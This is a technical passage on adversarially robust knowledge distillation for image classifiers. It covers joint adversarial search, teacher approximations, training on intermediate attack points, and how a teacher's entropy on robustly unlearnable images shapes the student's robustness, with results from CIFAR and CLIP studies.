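The joint search is the only one of the three that compares the two networks at the same point, as the definition of the confidence gap requires. However, it maximizes the KL divergence, and the point with the largest KL divergence may not have the largest gap. One pair of outputs in the previous section had a KL of 0.082 and a gap of only 0.01. With two classes, a teacher at 0.60 and a student at 0.45 have a KL of 0.045 and a gap of 0.15, but the search would choose the earlier pair. A search could maximize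 the difference in probability directly, but none of these methods does. In faithful distillation, the search also differs from the loss, because Lamb and colleagues define the search on ordinary probabilities and the loss on softened ones.

Two methods from October 2026 compare the networks on different inputs, so neither searches for the confidence gap. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) describes searching for two points at once, one for each network. The teacher must be at least as confident in the true class at its point as on the clean image. *CARD* (2026) describes searching for points where the teacher's output differs most from the student's output on the clean image, then updating the teacher instead of the student.

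### Gradients through the teacher

In the joint search, a change to the image changes both outputs, so the gradient has two parts. Let $J_S$ and $J_T$ be the matrices of derivatives of the student's and the teacher's logits with respect to the pixels. Then, with every output taken at $x'$,

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = J_S^\top (q-p) + J_T^\top\left(p \odot \left(\log\tfrac{p}{q} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right)\right),$$

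where $\odot$ multiplies the entries for each class. The first part describes how the student can move away from the teacher, and the second how the teacher can move away from the student. If the student's output is flat between the clean image and point C, the first part vanishes along the way and only the second leads there.

Training code often runs the teacher with gradient tracking switched off because the teacher's weights are fixed. In a joint search, this removes the second part of the gradient, which passes through the teacher, without causing an error. The code should freeze the teacher's weights but still compute gradients with respect to the teacher's input.

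Those gradients are expensive because the teacher is usually much larger than the student. Lee and colleagues measured the cost for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100. They kept AdaAD's loss and replaced its joint search with an ordinary PGD attack on the student. The three teachers are large, adversarially trained networks:

| Teacher | Minutes per epoch, joint search | Minutes per epoch, student only | AutoAttack accuracy, joint search | AutoAttack accuracy, student only |
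|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM-AT | 10.62 | 2.26 | 28.06% | 25.62% |
| LTD | 12.12 | 2.42 | 27.81% | 26.57% |
| IKL-AT | 10.91 | 2.27 | 26.89% | 23.37% |

With the BDM-AT teacher, the joint search took 4.7 times as long and used 4,711 MB of memory instead of 2,063 MB. Over their 200 epochs of training, that is about 35 hours instead of 7.5. It bought 2.4 percentage points of robust accuracy. (Adding a term that matches the two networks' input gradients raised the student-only version to 29.34%, at 3.36 minutes per epoch.)

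### Approximating the teacher

The joint search takes less computation if a linear approximation around the clean image replaces the teacher. Lee and colleagues found that robust networks are close to linear at this scale. When they added uniform random noise of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-100 images, the linear approximation's error was 1.2% to 1.6% of the output's size for the three teachers above.

The appendix to *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* turns this into an algorithm. Before the search, it runs the teacher once on the clean image to get the logits $\ell_T$, and once backwards to get the gradient of the true class's logit. At each step of the search, with $\delta$ for the current perturbation, it corrects that one logit:

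$$\tilde\ell_T^{\,y} = \ell_T^{\,y}(x) + \lambda\,\langle \nabla_x \ell_T^{\,y}(x),\, \delta\rangle$$

The other logits keep their clean values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The search then maximizes the KL divergence between the softmax of the corrected logits and the student's output at $x+\delta$. This reduces the backward passes through the teacher from ten to one. Correcting every logit would require a gradient for each class, or 100 backward passes on CIFAR-100, which is more than the original ten.

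Suppose the teacher's clean logits are 3, 1 and 0, the first class is correct, and the perturbation lowers its logit by 0.8. With $\lambda=1$ the corrected logits are 2.2, 1 and 0, and the teacher's estimated probability for the correct class falls from 0.84 to 0.71. If the same perturbation also raises the second logit by 0.6, the teacher's actual probability is 0.60. The search does not account for the change in the second logit, even if the teacher is perfectly linear.

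On CIFAR-10, the method that uses this approximation ran at 4.83 epochs per hour, nearly four times as fast as AdaAD at 1.23. ARD, which never backpropagates through the teacher, ran at 17.76. At these speeds, 200 epochs take about 41 hours with the approximation, 163 with AdaAD and 11 with ARD. The approximation barely reduced peak memory, from 26,795 to 26,301 MB, because it still needs one backward pass through the teacher.

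The paper reports that robustness stays comparable, but its comparisons also change how much weight each training image gets, so they do not isolate the approximation's effect. Lee and colleagues' linearity test is only partly reassuring because it used random noise, whereas a search looks for directions in which the outputs change a lot. An engineer who uses the approximation for speed should check the finished student using the real teacher. One equation in the appendix linearizes the student instead of the teacher, which contradicts the derivation and pseudocode, so anyone implementing the method should follow the pseudocode.

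### Changing only the search

Wang and colleagues proposed the joint search for MMARD because a robust teacher's outputs on clean images lie far from its decision boundary. They argue that a search based on those outputs, or on true labels, misses points near the boundary that carry useful information. To test this, they put the joint search into three existing methods and left the losses alone. One of these was IAD, a variant of ARD that relies less on the teacher where it seems unreliable. With a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, the results were:

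| Loss | Clean accuracy, original search | Clean accuracy, joint search | AutoAttack accuracy, original search | AutoAttack accuracy, joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 83.93% | 85.79% | 49.19% | 49.78% |
| IAD | 83.24% | 85.45% | 49.10% | 49.46% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 84.38% | 51.49% | 51.71% |

The improvements in clean accuracy are substantial, but those in robust accuracy are small enough to be chance.

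*Adversarially Robust Distillation by Reducing the Student-Teacher Variance Gap* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of its method, STARSHIP, one with a clean-target search and one with a joint search. Both versions also align statistics of the student's and teacher's internal features. The joint search raised AutoAttack accuracy from 53.76% to 54.42% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 29.35% to 28.25% on CIFAR-100. These are averages over ten random splits with error bars of at most 0.16 points, so both differences look real. The joint search also raised clean accuracy by more than half a point on each dataset.

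The joint search raised clean accuracy in all five comparisons, while its effect on robust accuracy varied. A likely reason is that the search focuses less on points where the student is wrong, so training pushes the student less strongly to keep its output constant.

MMARD combines the joint search with a perturbed-target loss and a further term. Without that term, MMARD is the same as AdaAD with $\alpha=1$, although Wang and colleagues did not include AdaAD in their comparison. This reduced version reached 84.06% clean accuracy and 52.05% under AutoAttack, about five and two points higher, respectively, than Zi and colleagues' result for the perturbed target in both the loss and the search, with the same teacher and student architecture. Zi and colleagues kept an extra loss term on clean images and may have left out the teacher's gradients. Whatever the cause, a joint search does not have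 to reduce accuracy that much.

The additional term in MMARD penalizes the student when the cosine of a certain angle differs from the teacher's. For each model, the angle is between the line from the true label to its output on the clean input and the line from the true label to its output on the perturbed input. This angle depends on which wrong classes gain probability but not on how much they gain in total, so a student can match the teacher's angle exactly and still have a large confidence gap. With only two classes, the cosine is always 1 and the term has no effect. Adding the term raised clean accuracy to 84.63% and AutoAttack accuracy to 52.50%. Doubling its weight reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 51.86%, below the result without the term.

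### Training on the whole attack path

A ten-step search visits nine intermediate points and normally discards them. With a step of 2/255, a pixel whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the edge of the ball after four steps, so the final point usually has many pixels at the edge. But the largest gap may be further inside the ball, as in the first section's example, where it occurred between the clean image and the point where the teacher was least confident.

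Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples*, train on the intermediate points as well. Their method, DARWIN, uses a true-label search on the student and then matches the student to the teacher at each point along the path. The teacher has to run forwards on these points, but the search needs no gradients through it. The loss at the $i$-th of $n$ points has the weight

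$$w_i = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{i}{n} + \gamma\,\frac{|p_y(x) - q_y(x^{(i)})|}{\text{largest such difference in the batch}}$$

with $\gamma = 0.5$. Later points therefore count for more, as do points where the student's confidence in the true class is far from the teacher's clean confidence. The second part of the weight would be zero at point C in the earlier table, despite the gap of 0.25 there. An engineer who wanted a faithful student could replace $p_y(x)$ with $p_y(x^{(i)})$, which the method already computes for its loss.

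DARWIN also has a second branch, which pushes images of other classes towards a chosen class. With a WideResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, Dong and colleagues tested the parts separately:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image and final point only | 83.09% | 50.66% | 57.34% | 25.32% |
| With intermediate points | 82.74% | 51.70% | 56.68% | 26.95% |
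| With the second branch | 84.68% | 51.21% | 59.23% | 26.18% |
| With both (DARWIN) | 84.48% | 52.24% | 59.12% | 27.26% |

The intermediate points raised robust accuracy by 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy slightly, but the second branch more than made up for that loss. For comparison, RSLAD reached 51.19% and 26.62% under AutoAttack with the same teacher. The intermediate points could plausibly narrow the confidence gap too, but these experiments did not measure it.

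### Signs of a weak search

The training loss is the loss at the point the search found, so a low value can mean either that the student matches its teacher or that the search missed points with a higher loss. The student also adapts to the search it trains against, so it can learn to agree with the teacher at the points that search reaches and still disagree elsewhere.

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. In their work on STARSHIP, Dong and colleagues also trained AdaAD students on CIFAR-10 with a one-step search. Compared with a ten-step search, clean accuracy barely changed, from 86.38% to 86.35%, but AutoAttack accuracy fell from 52.36% to 49.74%. For RSLAD, switching to one step raised clean accuracy from 84.42% to 85.16%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 51.36% to 48.30%.

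Testing a student on random noise can underestimate how far its outputs get from its teacher's. Lee and colleagues measured the average distance between the outputs of an AdaAD student and its BDM-AT teacher on CIFAR-100. It was 0.179 at random points in the ball and 0.253 at points found by a 20-step joint search. They also reported distances for ARD and RSLAD, but attacked each student with its own method's search. Only AdaAD's search maximizes the difference between student and teacher at the same point, so the figures for the other two probably understate their worst distances.

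A better check is to freeze the student and run the joint search for longer and from several starting points. Suppose the average KL is 0.005 after the ten steps used in training, which limits the average gap at those points to 0.05. If 100 steps find points with an average KL of 0.08, the limit rises to 0.20, and the training loss was misleading. Running this check on both training and test images helps identify the cause of a large gap. A large gap on the training images suggests that the training search was too weak, if the training loss is low, or that the student has not fitted its target, if the loss is high. If the gap is large only on the test images, the student has overfitted, and a stronger search may not help.

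## Choosing the teacher: why a more robust teacher can give a worse student

The loss and the search determine how a student learns from its teacher, but neither helps much if the teacher supplies poor targets. A fragile teacher gives wrong answers on perturbed images, and a student that matches it closely would copy them. Highly robust teachers can also produce poor students, for reasons that took researchers longer to find. In some of the experiments below, switching teachers changed the student's robust accuracy by about ten percentage points, whereas replacing ARD with RSLAD raised it by about two in Zi and colleagues' experiments.

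### Fragile teachers

Zi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with RSLAD and changed only the source of the soft labels. One source was label smoothing, which needs no teacher. It takes a fixed share of probability from the correct class and spreads it over the other classes.

| Source of soft labels | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack accuracy, end of training |
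|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Ordinary teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

The student reached 42.87% robust accuracy even though its ordinary teacher has almost none, because RSLAD uses the teacher's output on the clean image as the target. That output is close to the hard label, so training the student to give it on the perturbed image is close to ordinary adversarial training, which reached 45.83% in the same paper.

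Zi and colleagues conclude that soft labels from non-robust sources do not improve robustness. That is slightly too strong for label smoothing, which beat adversarial training with hard labels by two points at the best checkpoint. However, the two students had different losses and training schedules, and the advantage had almost disappeared by the end of training.

A robust teacher's targets contain more than its confidence in the top class. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 using clean images only. With no search for perturbations, the student could get its robustness only from the teacher's targets. They then altered the teacher's logits before training and measured accuracy under the first two attacks in AutoAttack:

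| Teacher's logits | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Largest kept, the other nine shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| Same shuffle, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values in an ordinary network's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

Keeping the three largest logits in place preserved almost 80% of the student's robustness, and keeping seven preserved 99%. The student's robustness therefore depends on learning which wrong classes are plausible for each image, and in what order. The teacher misclassified about a fifth of the training images, and these mistakes contained some of this information. Correcting them gave the student much higher clean accuracy but removed its remaining robustness.

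The exact targets matter less when the student also trains on perturbed images. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung corrected a teacher's mistakes during adversarial distillation, and the student's AutoAttack accuracy only fell from 50.35% to 50.07%. But that teacher classified about 99% of the training images correctly even when they were perturbed to attack the student, so there was little to correct.

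### When the target should be a fragile model's clean output

Sometimes a fragile model is the right teacher because other software already depends on its outputs. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors, called embeddings, that point in similar directions when an image and caption match. Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder as their first stage. An engineer who wants to make the encoder robust without retraining those models has to keep the embeddings of clean images unchanged.

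*Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced a method for this called FARE. It starts from the original encoder $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ and fine-tunes a copy $\phi$ to reduce

$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \left\|\phi(x') - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\right\|_2^2 .$$

FARE has the structure of a clean-target loss, with embeddings in place of class probabilities. It needs no labels and no text encoder. It also needs no separate term for clean images, because the ball includes the clean image. If the maximum over the ball is small, the two encoders nearly agree on the clean image too.

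The clean target is essential here. The copy starts out identical to the original, so with the perturbed target $\phi_{\text{Org}}(x')$ the loss would be zero from the start, and training would leave the copy as fragile as before. Even a student with different starting weights would approach the original's fragile behaviour as its loss fell.

CLIP classifies an image by comparing the direction of its embedding with the directions of several captions, using the cosine of the angle between them. A theorem in *Robust CLIP* shows that small changes in an embedding preserve these cosines. The triangle inequality gives a bound of this kind. For image embeddings $a$ and $b$ and any text embedding $t$,

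$$|\cos(a,t) - \cos(b,t)| \;\le\; \left\|\frac{a}{\|a\|} - \frac{b}{\|b\|}\right\| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|a-b\|}{\max(\|a\|,\|b\|)} .$$

If the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, no cosine changes by more than 0.1.

*Sim-CLIP* (2024), a later method, criticises FARE's choice of distance. In a high-dimensional space, an image's embedding may be almost as far from that of its perturbed copy as from that of an unrelated image, so a moderate distance is weak evidence of whether the meaning survived. The bound above weakens this objection by guaranteeing similar cosines when the distance is small compared with the embedding's length, but training may stop well before the distance is that small.

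FARE trains the new encoder to match the original on clean images but to differ from it on perturbed ones. That difference is the intended correction, so an engineer should not try to reduce it. A small confidence gap is a sensible goal only when the teacher's behaviour under perturbation is worth copying.

### Strong teachers that fail

Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to distill a ResNet-18 from six robust teachers of increasing size. The student's robustness rose with the teacher's size up to a WideResNet-34-10 (depth 34, width 10), about 4.5 times as large as the student, and then fell. They called this robust saturation and suggested that the larger teachers were too complex for the student to learn from.

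Their experiment changed the teachers' source as well as their size. They trained the four smaller teachers themselves with TRADES but took the two largest from another group, and the fall began exactly where the source changed.

Lee and Chung's larger comparison in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* covers 15 teachers from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, and six distillation methods. Their RSLAD results for four of the teachers, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it, are:

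| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Robust overfitting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 |
| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 |

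The most robust teacher's student scored eight points lower than the least robust teacher's. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.46%, and five of the 15 teachers produced students that averaged less than that over the six methods. Across all 15, the correlation between a teacher's AutoAttack accuracy and its students' average is −0.33, so the usual ranking of robust models doesn't help in choosing a teacher.

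The teacher's size does not explain the results either. Four of the 15 teachers are WideResNet-28-10 networks with the same number of parameters, yet their students' averages range from 41.8% to 48.5%. One teacher is a ResNet-18, the same size as the student, and its students average only 45.4%.

The failing teachers were much more confident on perturbed images. The usual measure is the entropy of their output,

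$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i ,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and $\ln C$ when all $C$ classes are equally likely. With ten classes, the maximum is about 2.30. The Gowal and Bartoldson teachers had low entropy on images perturbed against the student, while the Rebuffi and Chen teachers had a broad range of values.

The Gowal and Bartoldson teachers were usually right even when their entropy was high. Lee and Chung checked them on the perturbed training images where their entropy was highest, and both classified more than 94% correctly.

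### Transferable samples and adversarial variance

Lee and Chung looked for the cause in how the teacher reacts to attacks made against the student. Let $x_S$ be the training image perturbed to fool the student and $x_T$ the same image perturbed to fool the teacher. They call the sample transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}(p(x_S)\,\|\,p(x)) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(p(x_S)\,\|\,p(x_T)) .$$

A sample is transferable if the teacher's output under the student's attack is closer to its output under the teacher's own attack than to its output on the clean image. Suppose there are two classes and the teacher's probability for the correct one is 0.95 on the clean image and 0.40 at $x_T$. If it is 0.60 at $x_S$, the sample is transferable, because the divergence is 0.56 from the clean output and 0.08 from the output at $x_T$. If it is 0.90 at $x_S$, the divergences are 0.02 and 0.55, so the sample is not transferable.

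With RSLAD, 98.1% of training images were transferable for the Chen teacher and 67.7% for Rebuffi, but only 19.9% for Bartoldson and 14.9% for Gowal. Across the 15 teachers, this share correlates with the students' average robust accuracy at 0.94.

The second quantity they measured was adversarial variance, which shows how much a student's output under attack depends on the particular images it trained on. They split the training set in half, distilled one student from each half and attacked both on the test images. If $\hat q$ is one student's output under attack and $\bar q$ is the normalized geometric mean of the two students' outputs, the variance is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,\hat q)$. The expected cross-entropy under attack is this variance plus a bias term that measures how far $\bar q$ is from the true label. (With hard labels, the remaining noise term is zero.)

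For example, if one student gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.4, the variance is 0.09. The average variance was 0.083 with the Bartoldson teacher and 0.306 with the Gowal teacher, but only 0.027 with Rebuffi and 0.006 with Chen. Students of the two confident teachers, Bartoldson and Gowal, therefore learned much that was specific to their half of the data.

The best evidence that confidence causes the trouble comes from an experiment with a single teacher, whose size, architecture and training therefore stayed the same. Lee and Chung mixed the hard label into the Rebuffi teacher's targets in increasing proportions. Adversarial variance and robust overfitting both rose steadily with the hard label's share.

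The evidence for transferability itself is weaker, because the measurement depends on the student as well as the teacher. Attacks on an overfitted student may produce different perturbations from attacks on one that has not overfitted, so a low share of transferable samples could partly result from failed distillation. In another test, Lee and Chung trained a student on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs and then continued with only the 4,839 that were transferable at that point. It finished with 44.00% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 43.05% for a student that continued with only the other images and 44.42% for one that kept them all. The transferable images contributed far more to robustness per image, but dropping the others did not make the student more robust than keeping them all.

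### SAAD: weighting images by the teacher's uncertainty

Sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD) keeps every image but gives more weight to those on which the teacher is uncertain. For each perturbed training image $x'_i$, it multiplies the distillation loss by the teacher's entropy there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAAD}} = \frac1N\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}(x'_i), \qquad w_i = H(p(x'_i)) .$$

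The underlying loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}$ is AdaAD's loss plus a term that matches the two networks' input gradients. The weight on each image is the entropy of the teacher's prediction, used in place of transferability, which would require a separate attack on the teacher to measure. If the teacher gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.99 on one image and spreads the rest evenly, the weight is 0.08. If it gives that class 0.50 on a second image and again spreads the rest evenly, the weight is 1.79, so the second image counts 23 times as much.

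Lee and Chung offer a lower bound on transferability as motivation. The difference between the two sides of the definition above is at least $H(p(x_S)) + \log m$, where $m$ is the smallest probability in the teacher's output at $x_T$. They warn that the bound can be uninformative for confident teachers, but it is never above zero for any teacher, because the entropy is at most $\log C$ and the smallest of $C$ probabilities is at most $1/C$. The bound therefore can't show that a sample is transferable by a positive margin.

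The case for entropy therefore rests on experiments. For the Gowal teacher, a randomly chosen transferable sample had higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-transferable one about 77% of the time. The weights must also come from the perturbed image, because using the teacher's entropy on the clean image lowered AutoAttack accuracy by more than two points with both failing teachers.

A variant called SAAD-C adds a term for clean images, weighted towards those that SAAD mostly ignores:

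$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAAD-C}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAAD}} + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i\left(1-\frac{w_i}{\ln C}\right)\mathrm{KL}(p(x_i)\,\|\,q(x_i)) .$$

With the Gowal teacher and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no teacher | 82.70% | 46.46% |
| AdaAD with gradient matching | 85.67% | 44.76% |
| The same, with weight averaging | 86.09% | 48.18% |
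| SAAD | 83.69% | 50.35% |
| SAAD-C, $\beta=0.2$ | 86.39% | 49.72% |

SAAD includes weight averaging, which replaces the student's final weights with their average over the later epochs. Weight averaging accounts for 3.4 of the 5.6 points by which SAAD beats the plain version of its loss. The remaining 2.2 points are a fairer estimate of what its other changes contribute.

SAAD also improved on earlier distillation methods with the Bartoldson teacher (50.34%), on CIFAR-100 (27.58% compared with 24.81% for the next best) and, by about one point, on Tiny-ImageNet. SAAD-C recovers clean accuracy with little loss of robustness as long as $\beta$ stays small. Raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.3 increased clean accuracy to 88.13% but cut AutoAttack accuracy to 42.65%.

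Changing the teacher works better than changing the weighting. With a larger Chen teacher, a WideResNet-34-20, AdaAD reached 52.43% without any weighting, and SAAD reached 52.69%. SAAD is mainly useful when the teacher can't be changed.

Neither version of SAAD is a natural choice for someone who wants a faithful student. SAAD improves robustness partly by putting less weight on matching the teacher where the teacher is most confident, and an operator with a confidence threshold would act on those images. Lee and Chung did not measure the confidence gap, but the weighting puts little pressure on the student to close it there. SAAD-C's extra term encourages a match on those images only when they are clean.

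### Images that the student cannot learn

In a later paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung asked which training images cause the overfitting. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: ordinary adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers. They took each network at its peak robust accuracy and attacked it on all 50,000 training images. All 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 images, which Lee and Chung call the robustly unlearnable set.

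The set depends on the network and on the size of the perturbation. At the usual radius of 8/255, it contained 8,979 images for the smaller MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for a WideResNet-34-10. For ResNet-18, it shrank to 642 images at 4/255 and 38 at 2/255. A larger network can learn many of these images, and a small network can learn most of them if the perturbations are small enough, so they are not simply mislabelled or corrupted.

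Lee and Chung then shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and repeated ordinary adversarial training. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those images with the shuffled labels, and its test accuracy changed over training almost as it had before. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images severely reduced test accuracy. So the network fits the unlearnable images by memorizing them, which does not help it with new images.

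In another experiment, unlearnable images made up between 0% and 20% of the training set. As the share rose, ordinary adversarial training and distillation from the Gowal teacher both overfitted more. Distillation from the Chen teacher remained stable even at 20%. The student's robust accuracy on the training images levelled off below 100%, which suggests that it had not fitted the unlearnable images.

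### A two-layer model of good and bad teachers

To explain this difference, Lee and Chung analysed a much simpler problem with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Each input consists of several patches, one carrying the signal and the rest containing random noise. The signal lies along a direction $u$ in learnable examples and along another direction $v$ in unlearnable ones. The student is a two-layer network whose weights have no component along $v$, so it cannot detect that signal.

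Both teachers are robust and confident on the learnable examples. The good teacher's output does not depend on $v$, so it gives each class a probability of 0.5 on unlearnable examples. The bad teacher can use $v$ and is confident on those examples too. It is the better classifier, and is called "bad" only because of its effect on this student.

The gradient shows why the outcomes differ. Let $m$ be the student's margin on the perturbed input, meaning its output multiplied by the true label, and let $t$ be the teacher's probability for the true label on the clean input. The distillation loss has the derivative

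$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = \sigma(m) - t ,$$

where $\sigma(m)$ is the student's probability for the true label. As in the earlier section on losses, this is the student's probability minus the teacher's. On an unlearnable example, an untrained student's probability is about 0.5. With the good teacher, the gradient is then about zero and the student has nothing to fit. With the bad teacher, $t$ is almost 1 and the gradient is about −0.5, which keeps pushing the student to become more confident. Since the student cannot see the signal, it can only raise its margin by memorizing the noise in that example.

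Their theorem states that, with high probability, the student learns the useful direction $u$ from either teacher. What happens next depends on the teacher:

- With the good teacher, the student's response to noise stays at the level it had before training, and its robust test error on learnable examples approaches zero.
- With the bad teacher, the student memorizes noise in at least one unlearnable example. An attacker can exploit what it memorized, and the robust test error is at least about one half, no better than guessing.

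Adversarial training with hard labels behaves like the bad teacher. Without unlearnable examples, it generalizes well.

The proof requires each patch's dimension $d$ to exceed roughly $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, and allows at most about $\log d$ unlearnable examples. The attack must be stronger than the noise but weaker than the signal, and training must use small initial weights and a small learning rate. Where a teacher is confident, its margin must be at least proportional to $d$, which makes its soft labels almost identical to hard ones. During training, the attack can change only the signal patch. The guarantee for the good teacher holds only for a limited number of training steps, but that limit comes after the point where the bad teacher's student memorizes noise.

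CIFAR-10 does not come close to meeting these conditions. Its images have 3,072 pixel values, while the square of its training set size is 2.5 billion, and its unlearnable images number in the thousands. The theorem therefore proves only that the mechanism is possible, and we need the experiments for evidence that it operates in real networks. Lee and Chung saw the same behaviour in a simulation with $d=100$ and $N=200$, which is somewhat reassuring because that setup also violates the condition on dimension.

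### Two teachers and five methods

The theory predicts that the teacher's confidence matters whichever distillation loss the student uses. Lee and Chung tested this on CIFAR-10 with two teachers, a Gowal WideResNet-70-16 and the Chen WideResNet-34-20. On the unlearnable images, the Gowal teacher's average entropy was 0.059 and the Chen teacher's was 1.882, which is about what a network would have if it divided its probability evenly among six or seven classes. The Gowal teacher is more robust, with 66.10% AutoAttack accuracy compared with 57.71%.

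| Method | AutoAttack accuracy, low-entropy teacher | AutoAttack accuracy, high-entropy teacher | Overfitting, low-entropy teacher | Overfitting, high-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% | 8.04 | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% | 7.62 | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% | 7.42 | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% | 8.03 | 0.50 |
| AdaAD with gradient matching | 43.91% | 52.73% | 5.06 | 0.71 |
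| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% | 7.23 | 0.53 |

The high-entropy teacher produced a better student with every method, and the worst method with that teacher beat the best method with the other by almost five points. Clean accuracy averaged 85.10% with the high-entropy teacher and 84.33% with the other.

These figures describe students at the end of training, which makes the low-entropy teacher look worse than it would with early stopping. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its students finished 12.5 points behind on average. If the overfitting figures refer to the same attack, stopping every student at its peak would roughly halve that difference, to about 5.8 points, and the low-entropy teacher would still be clearly worse.

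Two teachers differ in many ways besides entropy, so a comparison of many teachers gives stronger evidence. Lee and Chung compared 19 teachers using one distillation method and found a correlation above 0.9 between a teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images and its student's robust accuracy. The teacher's own clean and robust accuracy were poor predictors.

### Capacity, transferability and unlearnable images

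The 15-teacher comparison contradicts the original explanation for robust saturation, which was that a small student cannot follow a large teacher. If that were the cause, teachers of equal size should produce about equally good students, and a teacher no larger than the student should be safe, but neither prediction held.

Capacity still matters through the unlearnable set, the images that the student is too small to learn robustly. A teacher's effect on the student depends on whether the teacher is confident on those images. Large teachers may be more likely to be confident on them, but size does not determine it. This would explain why robust saturation appears in some comparisons but not others.

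The same explanation applies to transferability. If a teacher recognizes an image by features that the student cannot use, a perturbation meant to fool the student will often leave the teacher's answer unchanged. The sample is then non-transferable, and the teacher's entropy on it is low. Lee and Chung came to treat transferability as a symptom and the unlearnable images as the cause.

One result doesn't fully fit the idea that the teacher uses features the student can't learn. Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18, saved it at its peak and again at the end of training, and used each version to teach a new ResNet-18. The peak version reduced overfitting in the student, while the final version increased it. Both versions had the student's architecture and had trained on the same images, so the final version probably became confident by memorizing. Seguin and colleagues similarly found in 2021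 that teachers trained for too long stayed robust but could no longer pass their robustness on.

A teacher can therefore become confident on these images by learning better features or by memorizing them, and the student receives the same harmful gradient either way. All of these findings are consistent with students overfitting when they can match the confidence of their targets only by memorizing. The experiment that mixed hard labels into one teacher's targets supports this most directly, because it changed only the targets' confidence.

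### Screening candidate teachers

Constructing the exact unlearnable set takes 60 training runs. Lee and Chung found that a single reference network works almost as well, which makes it practical to compare teachers before distilling from any of them:

1. Train the student's architecture with ordinary adversarial training at the radius of interest. Keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on a validation set.
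2. Attack this reference network on every training image with ten-step PGD. Save the perturbed images that it misclassifies.
3. Run each candidate teacher on those saved images and compute the average entropy of its output at a temperature of 1. Do not attack the teacher itself.
4. Discard the candidates with the lowest entropy. Among the rest, prefer high entropy together with good clean accuracy.
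5. Distill from the best two or three, and continue past the first cut in the learning rate, where overfitting usually begins. Drop any teacher whose student does no better than a TRADES network trained without a teacher.

The screening requires one adversarial training run and one attack on the training set. After that, each further candidate needs only a forward pass over the saved images.

Lee and Chung give no entropy threshold for choosing a teacher, but their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 offer some guidance. At a radius of 8/255, teachers with entropies of 0.198 and 0.872 (9% and 38% of the ten-class maximum) gave students with robust accuracies of 41.85% and 44.39%. Teachers with entropies of 1.582 and 1.906 (69% and 83% of the maximum) gave students with 53.48% and 55.47%. For datasets with more classes, dividing the entropy by its maximum, $\ln C$ for $C$ classes, is a reasonable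 starting point, though nobody has shown that the same values apply. The choice of teacher matters less at a radius of 2/255, where the unlearnable set almost disappears. All four students were within two points of one another there, and the ranking by entropy no longer held exactly.

Entropy can also mislead, because dividing all of a teacher's logits by a large constant raises it on every image without changing any decision. A teacher that is uncertain on every image would therefore pass the test. Computing the entropy on images that the reference network classifies correctly under attack as well can reveal this problem, because a useful teacher should be clearly more confident on those images than on the saved ones.

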